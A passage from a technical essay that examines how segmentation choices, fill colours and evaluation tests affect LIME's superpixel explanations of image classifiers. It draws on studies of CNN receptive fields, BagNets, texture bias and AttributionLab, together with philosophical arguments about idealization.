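Every row concerns the same network and the same 85 images. Tuning quickshift's settings raised the overlap with the human markings from 0.52 to 0.89 without changing how the network classifies cells. A reader who saw only the default explanations might have concluded that the network often used the wrong part of the image. The last row alone would have suggested that it used almost exactly the regions people had marked.

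To make the comparison fair, Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except default quickshift to maximize this overlap. But this means the human markings helped determine the explanations that were then scored against those markings. They also don't mention using separate images for the tuning. The high scores therefore show that these algorithms can produce a region that matches a human marking on this kind of image, which is a measure of plausibility. Plausibility may be related to faithfulness here, since a network this accurate probably does respond to the parasite, but the experiment doesn't test that.

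The highest figures are also surprisingly high. For a hand-marked area of 1,000 pixels, a Jaccard index of 0.98 allows only about 20 pixels of disagreement, and two people outlining the same stain would probably differ by more. The figures may be this high because the calculation counted pixels outside both areas as agreement. If the marked area and the highlighted region each covered 3% of the image and didn't overlap at all, that method would give 0.94 instead of 0. Schallner and colleagues describe the index only as a measure of how similar two sets are, so it's unclear whether this happened. They warn that their ranking of the algorithms may not hold for other kinds of images.

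The dependence on segmentation matters for studies that use such overlaps to draw conclusions about networks. In *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) trained twelve networks to recognise facial expressions and used LIME to produce a heat map for each network and expression. They compared these maps with the parts of the face that psychologists associate with each expression. The overlap averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.21 for the worst network to 0.31 for the best, and they concluded that the networks align with human perception only to a limited extent. They may be right, but a low overlap could come partly from the explainer, because changing the segmentation alone changed the overlap on the malaria images by 0.46, more than four times the gap between their best and worst networks.

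### Ratings and predictions by users

The choice of regions has an equally large effect on how much people like an explanation. Knab and colleagues asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5, based on their intuitive understanding and the predicted class. LIME produced all the explanations. The researchers adjusted the segmentation algorithms to give similar numbers of regions, so the ratings didn't simply reflect a preference for coarse or fine divisions.

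Quickshift received an average rating of 1.99, watershed 2.59, SLIC 3.01 and Felzenszwalb 3.25. Regions from SAM (Segment Anything), a large network trained to outline objects, received 4.16 and were the favourite in 60% of cases. A whole guitar is easier to understand than a few fragments of it. Knab and colleagues caution that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, and they tested separately whether they do.

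People's opinion of where the highlight falls can affect their opinion of the whole explanation. *LLEXICORP* (2025) explains convolutional networks through visual concepts, each with a highlighted area and a written description. Its user study found 61% agreement that the highlighted areas were right, and participants were less likely to find an explanation useful when they doubted the location. When they accepted both the concept and the highlighted area, they called the explanation useful 89% of the time. Participants were judging whether the highlight matched the picture, which they could do without knowing anything about the network's computation.

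Asking people to predict what the network will do is more informative. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) did this in *Keeping Parts Honest*, a pilot study with 33 participants and photographs of birds. They compared Grad-CAM with three part-based classifiers, which divide the bird into regions such as the head and wings and report how much evidence each region provides. None of the methods used LIME's superpixels, but their explanations have a similar appeal because they attribute a decision to regions people can recognise.

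Tomczyk and colleagues also masked each part with its mean colour and measured how much of the classifier's evidence was still attributed to that part. If the evidence came from that part, masking should have removed most of it.

| Method | Participants' correct predictions of the model's decision | Evidence still credited to a masked part |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 51.5% | 5.9% |
| ProtoViT | 46.5% | 82.5% |
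| Grad-CAM | 38.4% | not measured |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3% | 66.0% |

IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own method, did best in both columns, and they suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to predict. The other rows give little support for this. ProtoViT credited masked parts with more evidence than PDiscoFormer did, yet participants predicted its decisions better. The methods also explained different networks, some of which may be more predictable, and with 33 participants, only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was statistically significant. The masking result is more striking because it shows that a classifier can highlight a bird's wing and attribute strong evidence to it when most of that evidence comes from elsewhere in the picture, and a viewer couldn't tell this from the highlighted wing.

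### When the highlighted region exposes a mistake

The wolf and husky experiment described earlier is better evidence that people can learn something true from highlighted superpixels, because Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their classifier relied on snow. Eight of the ten predictions they showed the students were correct. The other two were a husky on snow that the classifier labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. Both before and after seeing LIME's explanations, the students said whether they would trust the classifier, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals.

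Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or background. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 students identified it, roughly twice as many as before, and most of those who had trusted the classifier no longer did. The students who had mentioned snow at the beginning had also suggested other patterns, and they were much more certain about the snow after seeing the explanations.

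The study had no control group that saw randomly highlighted regions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from LIME's scores. If snow covers 24 of a photograph's 60 superpixels, five superpixels highlighted at random would include some snow 93% of the time, and greying out the animal might by itself draw attention to the background. Some students may also have noticed the snow because they were looking at the photographs again.

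Snow is also an easy case for superpixels. It covers a large area, so its effect is spread over many regions. If two runs put different patches of snow in the top five, the user learns the same thing from both. The exact boundaries don't matter much either, since a piece of snow is recognisable wherever the algorithm cuts it.

The classifier also suited LIME's surrogate. It was a logistic regression on features from an early Inception layer that responds to small patches of the image. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so before that conversion the classifier's output was a sum of local contributions, much like the surrogate's formula. A deep network that recognises a wolf from a combination of features far apart in the image would be harder to explain this way.

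The fill colour probably also contributed to the snow's high score. Ribeiro and colleagues describe hidden superpixels as greyed out, and grey looks different from snow. LIME now fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour by default, which changes snow about as little as it changes a plain blue sky. With that fill, the background could have received a much lower score.

A shortcut that occupies a small part of the image is harder to expose. Telnoff and colleagues found that superpixel explanations often obscured a network's reliance on the identification codes printed on scanned documents.

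## How a convolutional network processes an image, and why it needs no superpixels

An identification code on a scanned document consists of thin dark strokes on white paper. A convolutional neural network (CNN) can detect these strokes from the contrast between neighbouring pixels, without first grouping pixels together. It doesn't need to group pixels in photographs either. Inception scored the guitar picture for "electric guitar" with no step that divides the picture into a fretboard, a body and a paw.

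### From pixels to a class score

The basic operation is the convolution, which uses a filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 throughout its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column. On a patch of uniform brightness 0.7, the result is 3 × (0.7 − 0.7) = 0. If the left column of the patch is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the result is 3. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The network then usually replaces negative results with zero.

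Training sets the weights, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it appears. Each layer has many filters. VGG-16, an older network that several experiments in this section use, has 64 filters in its first layer, which turns the three colour values at each position into 64 numbers. The full set of results from one filter is a channel. A filter in the second layer covers a 3 by 3 patch in all 64 channels, so it has 576 weights and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or stripes.

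The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the original image that can influence it. With 3 by 3 filters, the field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer. A unit in the second layer combines nine neighbouring units, whose fields together span 5 pixels. Each further layer adds one pixel on each side, so the field is 2L + 1 pixels wide after L layers. After five layers it is 11 pixels wide, and the fields of two neighbouring units share 10 of their 11 columns. A pixel in the middle of the image influences 121 positions in that layer, whereas a segmentation algorithm assigns it to one superpixel.

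At this rate, a network would need 112 layers before one unit's receptive field could cover the full width of a 224-pixel image. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. VGG-16 divides each channel into blocks of 2 by 2 positions and keeps only the largest value in each block, which halves the width of the grid. Neighbouring positions are then two pixels apart in the original image, so the next 3 by 3 filter widens the receptive field by four pixels instead of two. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, with pooling after each group.

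| Group of layers | Number of layers | Size of the grid | Width of the receptive field at the end of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 224 by 224 | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 112 by 112 | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 3 | 56 by 56 | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 3 | 28 by 28 | 92 pixels |
| 5 | 3 | 14 by 14 | 196 pixels |

Without pooling, 13 layers would give a receptive field only 27 pixels wide. The pooling blocks are exclusive regions in the sense that they don't overlap, but they are the same fixed squares whatever the image shows, and the values inside them come from overlapping patches of the image.

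ResNet-50's final convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions, then calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages, plus a constant. Applying the weights and constant at each position before averaging gives the same result, so the class score is also the average of 49 local scores. This resembles LIME's surrogate, which adds up one number per region, but a local score can depend on much of the photograph because each position's receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide and extends past the edges of the image.

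None of these steps requires the evidence for a class to lie inside a patch of uniform colour, so the evidence can be a texture that covers several superpixels, the edge where two of them meet, or a pattern spread over the whole image.

### A unit that measures contrast

An edge between two regions is enough to cause problems for a superpixel explanation. Suppose a unit computes |a − b|, where a and b are the brightness values of two neighbouring pixels. A network can compute this with two filters, one for a − b and one for b − a. It sets negative results to zero, and a unit in the next layer adds the two results. In the photograph, the first pixel is in a white superpixel A and the second is in a black superpixel B, so a = 1, b = 0 and the output is 1.

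With two regions there are only four masks, so the scores can be worked out exactly. The table gives equal weight to all four.

| Fill | Output: both visible | Output: only A visible | Output: only B visible | Output: both hidden | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
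| Each region's mean colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black in A, white in B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the credit goes to A with black fill, because hiding B replaces black with black, and to B with white fill. For any single fill of brightness r between 0 and 1, A's score is 1 − r and B's score is r. The surrogate reproduces all four outputs exactly in these cases, so R² is 1 whether the explanation highlights A, B or both. The Shapley values are the same as these scores, so KernelSHAP gives the same explanations. With LIME's default mean-colour fill, every copy is identical to the photograph, so both regions score zero.

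The user can't tell from the table that the unit measures contrast across a border. With black fill, a unit that outputs the brightness of pixel a would get the same explanation. If both regions are white, the brightness unit outputs 1 and the contrast unit outputs 0, but masking with black never produces that picture.

Only the last row, with a different fill in each region, separates |a − b| from the plain difference a − b. For the plain difference, the output is −1 when both regions are hidden, and each region scores 1. For the contrast unit, each region scores 0 and the surrogate accounts for none of the variation. The user can tell from this poor fit that something is missing, but has no such warning in the first three rows.

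A single superpixel that covered both pixels would avoid the problem. Hiding it with any uniform colour would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so its score would always be 1. But segmentation algorithms put boundaries at strong contrasts, and black against white is the strongest. Superpixels that follow outlines closely are therefore particularly likely to separate the pixels that a contrast unit compares.

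The example shows that a perfect fit is compatible with several contradictory highlights for one unit and one picture. We can't infer from it how often LIME's explanations of real networks are misleading in this way, because a real network combines many thousands of units, and the errors for single units may partly cancel out in the class score.

### What a network can do with small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify photographs when it never combines distant parts of them. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. This limited the receptive field of the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The resulting BagNets calculate a score for each class from every small patch and average these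 scores over the image, so the result doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The larger patch covers only 2% of a 224 by 224 image, slightly more than the average superpixel when the image is divided into 60. A network can therefore classify ImageNet photographs fairly well without recognising whole objects, although this alone doesn't prove that ordinary networks do the same.

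Because a BagNet's score is an average over patches, Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which patches contributed most. Fingers in front of a greenish background often counted as evidence for a tench, a fish, because people in the training photographs hold up their catch. Text counted as evidence for a book jacket, even when it was on a T-shirt. The network recognised grooms mainly by the transition from suit to neck. A segmentation algorithm would normally put dark cloth and skin in separate superpixels, so LIME would have to divide the credit for that transition between a piece of suit and a piece of neck, as it does with the two sides of the contrast unit.

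BagNets come closer to LIME's additive surrogate than most image networks do, but even their scores don't simply add up over superpixels. When a patch lies across a border between superpixels, the network's response to it depends on both sides together and need not equal the sum of what each side would produce alone. Brendel and Bethge point out that the effects of several changes to an image are guaranteed to add up only if the changes are separated by more than the width of a patch, a condition that neighbouring superpixels don't meet because they touch.

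They used this property to compare BagNets with ordinary networks. They divided each image into a grid of squares, replaced every second square in every second row with its mean colour, and recorded the change in the class score. They then replaced the same squares one at a time and added up the changes. For a BagNet with a suitable patch size, the two results are identical. For VGG-16, they correlated strongly once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts of the image hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions. The VGG-16 result gives some support to a surrogate that adds up separate effects, but it applies to distant regions rather than neighbouring ones.

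VGG-16 also resembled a BagNet when Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local patterns but destroys their overall arrangement. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, so the result can't be extended to them.

In a further test, the researchers covered 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and measured how far a network's confidence in its leading class fell. When they chose the squares using a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, ResNet-50's average probability for that class fell to 0.263. When they used DeepLIFT, the best of four methods that use the tested network's internals, it fell only to 0.379. The parts of an image that matter to a BagNet therefore seem to matter to ResNet-50 as well. However, some of the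 difference may come from the arrangement of the squares, since ResNet-50 reacts strongly to scattered patches.

### Texture or local shape

A 33-pixel patch can contain a texture, such as fur, or a small shape, such as a beak. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which matters more. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin. They then counted how often people and networks chose the shape's category and how often they chose the texture's, leaving out all other answers.

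People classified the images by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time and classified by texture the rest of the time, and VGG-16 relied on texture even more. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network classified by shape 81% of the time. The reliance on texture therefore depends on the training images and isn't an unavoidable result of convolution.

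BagNets also did poorly on the repainted photographs. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches ranked the right class among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones when trained and tested on them. ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted photographs, so it could use information from larger areas when small patches were not enough.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred "textures" also contained contours and other small shapes, and that the textures filled the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the picture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have led them towards shape. Above all, Burgert and colleagues argue that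 preferring one cue when two conflict is different from relying on that cue in an ordinary photograph.

They measured reliance on each kind of information by removing one kind at a time. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

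| | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance considerably. Their result is compatible with Brendel and Bethge's, because shuffling the tiles splits nearly all 33-pixel patches, including patches that contain a beak or the transition from a suit to a neck. The tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about one in forty of the possible patches lies completely inside a tile.

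But the cuts also create edges that no photograph contains, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these artefacts may affect the networks. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a more general problem in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. If accuracy drops more after shuffling than after smoothing, the network may rely more on shape, or shuffling may simply destroy more information. To compare how much information each destroys, they represented the images with fixed, hand-designed features and calculated the ratio of the distance between categories to the spread within each category. If smoothing or distortion reduces this ratio from 2 to 1, their index of damage is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

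Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion that leaves no cuts, and used a blur to suppress texture. At similar levels of damage on this index, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under the blur than under the distortion, which they interpret as stronger reliance on texture. However, the blur also affected contours, reducing two measures of edge preservation to 0.79 and 0.57, where 1 means no change. A network that relied on small, sharp shapes would therefore lose accuracy under the blur too. The hand-designed features may also lose information at a different rate from the networks' learned features.

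In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both earlier approaches. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second uses both cues far more. When allowed to choose among all their labels, convolutional networks recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the conflicting images. The original percentages thus come from images that the networks mostly failed to recognise. Kim and colleagues also say that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture.

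Researchers have not settled how much convolutional networks rely on texture and how much on local shape, but both are hard to represent with superpixels. A texture such as fur can cover twenty superpixels, each of which gets a small share of the credit. A local shape is defined by its contour, which is where segmentation algorithms try to draw the boundaries between superpixels.

How well LIME's default fill works depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied heavily on colour when trained on most of their medical datasets, and on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. The default fill keeps each region's mean colour, so it suits a network that classifies satellite images by the texture of fields better than one that detects a skin disease by a reddish patch.

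### Networks that form object-like groups

A network that doesn't need to divide an image into objects may still learn to do something similar. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that some vision transformers do. The researchers trained a probe, a small additional model, to predict from a network's inner activations whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. The probe was reliable for several large vision transformers, especially DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Comparisons between networks suggested that the ability comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

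The grouping weakens with distance. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) held object size fixed and found that the probability of the probe linking two patches of the same object fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them, levelling off above zero. Large objects contain more pairs of distant patches, so they were grouped more weakly. The network's representation of an object is therefore unlike a superpixel, in which every pixel is either in or out.

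These findings concern vision transformers and don't establish that convolutional networks form such groups. They also don't establish that the transformers use the groups to classify images, since a probe can extract information that the network doesn't use. The 2025 study did not settle whether the grouping causally affects performance in other tasks. Even a network that did use such groups might put a whole guitar in one group, whereas SLIC would divide it by colour. Some explainers therefore take their regions from the network's activations. A claim that a network uses particular regions to classify images has to be demonstrated for that network.

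### Rationalization or useful simplification

Some critics regard the mismatch between explainer and network as a reason to reject explanations like LIME's altogether. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because explanations of them "must be wrong", as Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes her. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a related criticism the rationalization objection. On this view, the explainer is like a person who invents a respectable reason for a decision after the fact. Fleisher sets out what he considers its best version:

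1. The explanation consists of a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. That model also reproduces the original's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide significant understanding.

It follows that such explanations don't provide significant understanding. Fleisher rejects the third premise but accepts the first two. LIME's surrogate is a simple sum, while a deep network is not, and a simple model that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary.

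The objection applies only in part to the contrast unit. The first premise holds, because the unit takes the size of a difference while the surrogate with black fill counts only whether A is visible. But the surrogate reproduces all four masked outputs perfectly, so a user who checked R² on the masked copies would see nothing wrong. The second premise holds only if the comparison includes other pictures, such as one in which both regions are white. The example also limits Rudin's claim, because the statement "Replacing A with black reduces the output by 1" is entirely correct. However, the highlighted picture doesn't distinguish that statement from "The unit detects brightness in A", which is wrong.

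As described earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately separated the parts that a person can read from the numbers that the classifier uses. LIME therefore doesn't claim to reveal the network's own units, and the network's lack of superpixels doesn't contradict it. But the choice of units can still mislead. "The border between A and B matters" is as easy to understand as "region A matters", and it is much closer to what the contrast unit does. The need for readable explanations is a reason to avoid single pixels, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer superpixels to borders.

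Fleisher replies that science is full of models that misrepresent things on purpose and still help people understand them. Philosophers call these distortions idealizations. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the interactions between gas molecules, which hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature. Leaving them out makes the relation between pressure, volume and temperature easier to see. Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates have three typical benefits of idealizations: they are simple, they flag what makes no important difference by setting it to zero, and they direct attention to the pattern the user cares about.

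The black-fill explanation of the contrast unit is simple, but it fails at flagging because it gives B a score of zero, although painting B white would change the output from 1 to 0. Fleisher counts one thing as a cause of another if changing the first changes the second, so B is a cause. The explanation therefore omits half of the comparison that the unit makes, whereas the gas law omits interactions whose effect is tiny in known conditions.

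Grey areas in LIME's display are also an unreliable flag for regions whose influence the surrogate has set to zero, which is how Fleisher reads them. The usual display greys out regions with large negative scores too.

Fleisher's third benefit is a better defence. Idealized models may leave out genuine causes to isolate one pattern, as when biologists assume an infinite population of vampire bats to study why the bats share food. The black-fill explanation isolates what happens when parts of the picture go dark, and it can help a user who knows that this is the pattern it describes. Fleisher also defends LIME's focus on inputs similar to the original, on the grounds that people can usually act on small changes. A loan applicant, for example, can use knowing that a slightly higher income would have been enough. This argument is weaker for photographs, because a typical LIME copy has lost half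 of its regions.

Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out such explanations in principle, and acknowledges that many current ones may be poorly supported. The contrast example is consistent with that, but it shows that calling a distortion an idealization doesn't settle whether the distortion is a good one, which is the question Sullivan addresses.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Black fill, also chosen for convenience, distorts the explanation of the contrast unit in a similar way. It gives all the credit to A, although the unit's output depends equally on B.

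Sullivan proposes that researchers first state the purpose of an explanation, then justify the kind of simplification it uses, test whether the simplification follows suitable rules, and check whether users understand its limits. One rule she considers is elimination, which requires that removing any feature the explanation marks as irrelevant leave the original model's decision unchanged. She knew of no experiment that tests exactly this, although Anchors searches for sets of superpixels with a similar property.

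For the contrast unit, two contradictory explanations pass this test. With black fill, B is supposedly irrelevant, and replacing it with black leaves the output at 1. With white fill, A is supposedly irrelevant, and replacing it with white also leaves the output at 1. But if the tester replaces B with white, the output falls to 0 and the first explanation fails. The rule therefore works for images only if the researcher specifies what "removing" a region means, which should depend on the purpose. Black is a good choice for an engineer who wants to know whether a shadow could affect the output, and white for one worried about glare, but neither is reliable for finding out what the unit computes.

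Sullivan also suggests combining several imperfect models, as chemists do with incompatible models of chemical bonds, so that each covers what another leaves out. A user could explain the contrast unit with black, white and grey fill and compare the results. Credit would move from A to B as the fill became brighter, which would at least show that the scores depend on the fill. Sullivan notes that such a collection needs a rule for combining its members, and that too many explanations can confuse people. Averaging the black and white results would hide their disagreement, because it would give each region 0.5, the same as mid-grey fill does.

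The usual display does badly by her last criterion, which is whether users understand the explanation's limits. Darkening A lowers the contrast unit's output, but darkening B does not. A picture with A highlighted and B greyed out does not show that this result comes from darkening the regions.

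## Tests of faithfulness when the segmentation is changed

As we saw with the contrast unit, even a perfect fit doesn't show which of several explanations is right. The same problem arises for real networks when the segmentation changes. Changing only the regions, with the network, image and fill fixed, gives a different explanation, and researchers need a way to tell whether it is better or worse. They mostly use four kinds of measure, which often disagree.

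### What each measure tests

Suppose a network scores a picture made of four equal regions. Region 1 adds 0.6 to the score when it is visible, region 2 adds 0.3, region 3 adds 0.1 and region 4 adds nothing.

R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the scores of masked copies. In this example, a surrogate with the weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 predicts every score exactly, so R² is 1. R² can be misleading if there are many regions and researchers calculate it on the copies they used to fit the surrogate. A regression with 300 weights reaches an R² of about 0.30 on 1,000 copies even if the scores are pure noise. On new copies, its R² would be zero or lower.

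Rank agreement between runs measures how consistently the explainer ranks the regions when it draws new random masks. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A worthless explanation can also have high agreement, as in the GLIME setting that probably hid no regions.

Insertion and deletion tests check the explanation's ranking of the regions against the network. Deleting the four regions from most to least important takes the score from 1 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the area under this curve is 0.25. Inserting them in the same order gives 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1, with an area of 0.75. Reversing the order would swap the two areas. The tests use only the order, so an explanation with the weights 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would get the same areas, although it greatly exaggerates region 1.

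A random order would give an average area of 0.5 on both tests. The two averages are equal for any network, because restoring randomly chosen regions produces the same kinds of picture as removing the others. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores is therefore a useful check. It should be well above zero for a good ranking and about zero for a random one. A low deletion score by itself may only mean that the network fails as soon as anything is missing.

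The fourth measure compares the explanation with the pixels that the network is known to use. It comes closest to testing faithful attribution directly, but it requires a network whose workings are known.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Researchers can't determine which features a network uses just by designing its training images. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on only two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network told them apart with 100% accuracy. It was still 100% accurate with only the shapes near the edges, but did no better than guessing with only the central shapes. An explanation that highlighted the edge shape alone would have been correct, but would have scored lower on a test that treated both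 shapes as the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of a convolutional network by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour in a picture, apart from the background. For whole numbers, it can compute a function I_N(x) that is 1 if x equals N and 0 otherwise. To detect a colour with the red, green and blue values R, G and B, it computes

C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2).

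For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives 3 − 2 = 1. A pixel of (255, 127, 10) matches only two of the three values, so it gives 2 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and the last step converts the totals into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore raises the winner's probability, every pixel of a competing colour lowers it, and background pixels have no effect.

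Each picture contains four patches, each a triangle, square or circle, on an almost black background with the values (20, 20, 20). Every patch has its own colour, but the program that draws the pictures randomly sets about half of each patch's pixels to the background colour, so the patches look speckled.

To compare an explanation with the truth, the researchers calculated precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution covers:

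P = Σ|a_u·g_u| / Σ|a_u| and R = Σ|a_u·g_u| / Σ|g_u|.

Here a_u is the attribution of pixel u, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and g_u is the pixel's true contribution, which is 1, −1 or 0. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only if both P and R are high. The researchers then tested whether LIME reached a given F1 score with three segmentations. The regions in the last row came from SAM, the large network that outlines objects.

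| Segmentation | Reaches an F1 of 0.5 | Reaches an F1 of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | No | No |
| Quickshift | Yes | No |
| SAM | Yes | Yes |

The network and the images were the same in every row, so this is direct evidence that segmentation alone can determine whether LIME finds the pixels that matter.

However, the pictures suit SAM unusually well. All the coloured pixels in a patch have the same effect on the output, so it is right to group them in one region that outlines the whole patch. The patch is also a simple shape on a plain background, which should be easiest for a program that outlines objects. The speckles probably make segmentation harder for algorithms that compare the colours of nearby pixels, because sharp changes occur throughout the patch. SAM would lose this advantage with a network that responds to fur or to the border between a suit and a neck, because the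 pixels that jointly affect the output need not form an object.

A region that outlines the patch perfectly can reach an F1 of only about 0.67, because about half of the pixels inside it are background. If the whole region gets an attribution of 1, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1). LIME with SAM passed at 0.6, close to the maximum for whole-patch regions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a more detailed explanation needs a finer segmentation, but the surrogate would then have more weights to estimate.

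A failure in this test is more informative than a pass. Failure on one network refutes any claim that the method works for all networks, but success on a network that counts colours does not show that the method will work on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

They also found that a small error in the fill colour could matter as much as the segmentation. Integrated gradients failed at an F1 of 0.5 when its baseline was pure black, the usual default, and passed when the baseline was the true background. The same happened with a method that slides a small covering square over the picture. The true background was so close to black that a person would hardly notice the difference, but the network had been built to treat only the true background as empty.

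### When masking distorts the test

Insertion and deletion tests also replace pixels with a fill colour, so the network's response to that colour can affect the test as well as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues examined this by adding channels to their network that respond to any colour except those of the patches and the background. These channels are randomly connected to the layers that count pixels, so an unfamiliar colour makes the output unpredictable. This creates an artificial missingness bias in a network for which the correct attribution is still known.

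The researchers ranked eight explanation methods, including LIME, by F1 score and then by three tests that mask pixels with pure black. The tests were insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which repeatedly hides N randomly chosen pixels and checks whether the change in the network's output correlates with the total attribution of the hidden pixels. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and the F1 scores.

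| Test | Network reacts to unseen colours | Network ignores unseen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On these figures, an insertion test is almost useless for determining which method is more faithful if the network reacts to the fill colour. All three tests did better when the network didn't react to it, although insertion still did poorly.

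The exact numbers are much less reliable than the idea behind them. With only eight methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither insertion figure can be distinguished from zero. The two columns also use different F1 scores, one based on pixels that support the winning colour and the other on all relevant pixels. Calculating the insertion correlations from the printed rankings gives about −0.36 and 0.76. In one place the appendix describes the second network as free of the effect, and in another as still susceptible to it.

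In a simpler version of the experiment, the network counted white pixels on a black background and output the remainder after dividing the count by 30. The tests filled masked pixels with the background colour, and their correlations with the F1 scores were 0.94 or higher for eleven methods. This high agreement is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues had changed the tests to effectively count the masked white pixels, which is almost the same as comparing the explanation with the truth.

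The danger is greatest when the explanation and the test use the same fill, as in some of the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier. A good result may then show only that the explanation predicts how black patches change the network's output, and most users want to know more than that.

### Scanned documents

AttributionLab did not use a trained network, so its results do not show how much segmentation matters in practice. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a standard collection with 16 types of document. They then explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which have similar layouts and were often confused by the network. They filled hidden regions with black, gave each region an even chance of being visible, and fitted the surrogate without a ridge penalty.

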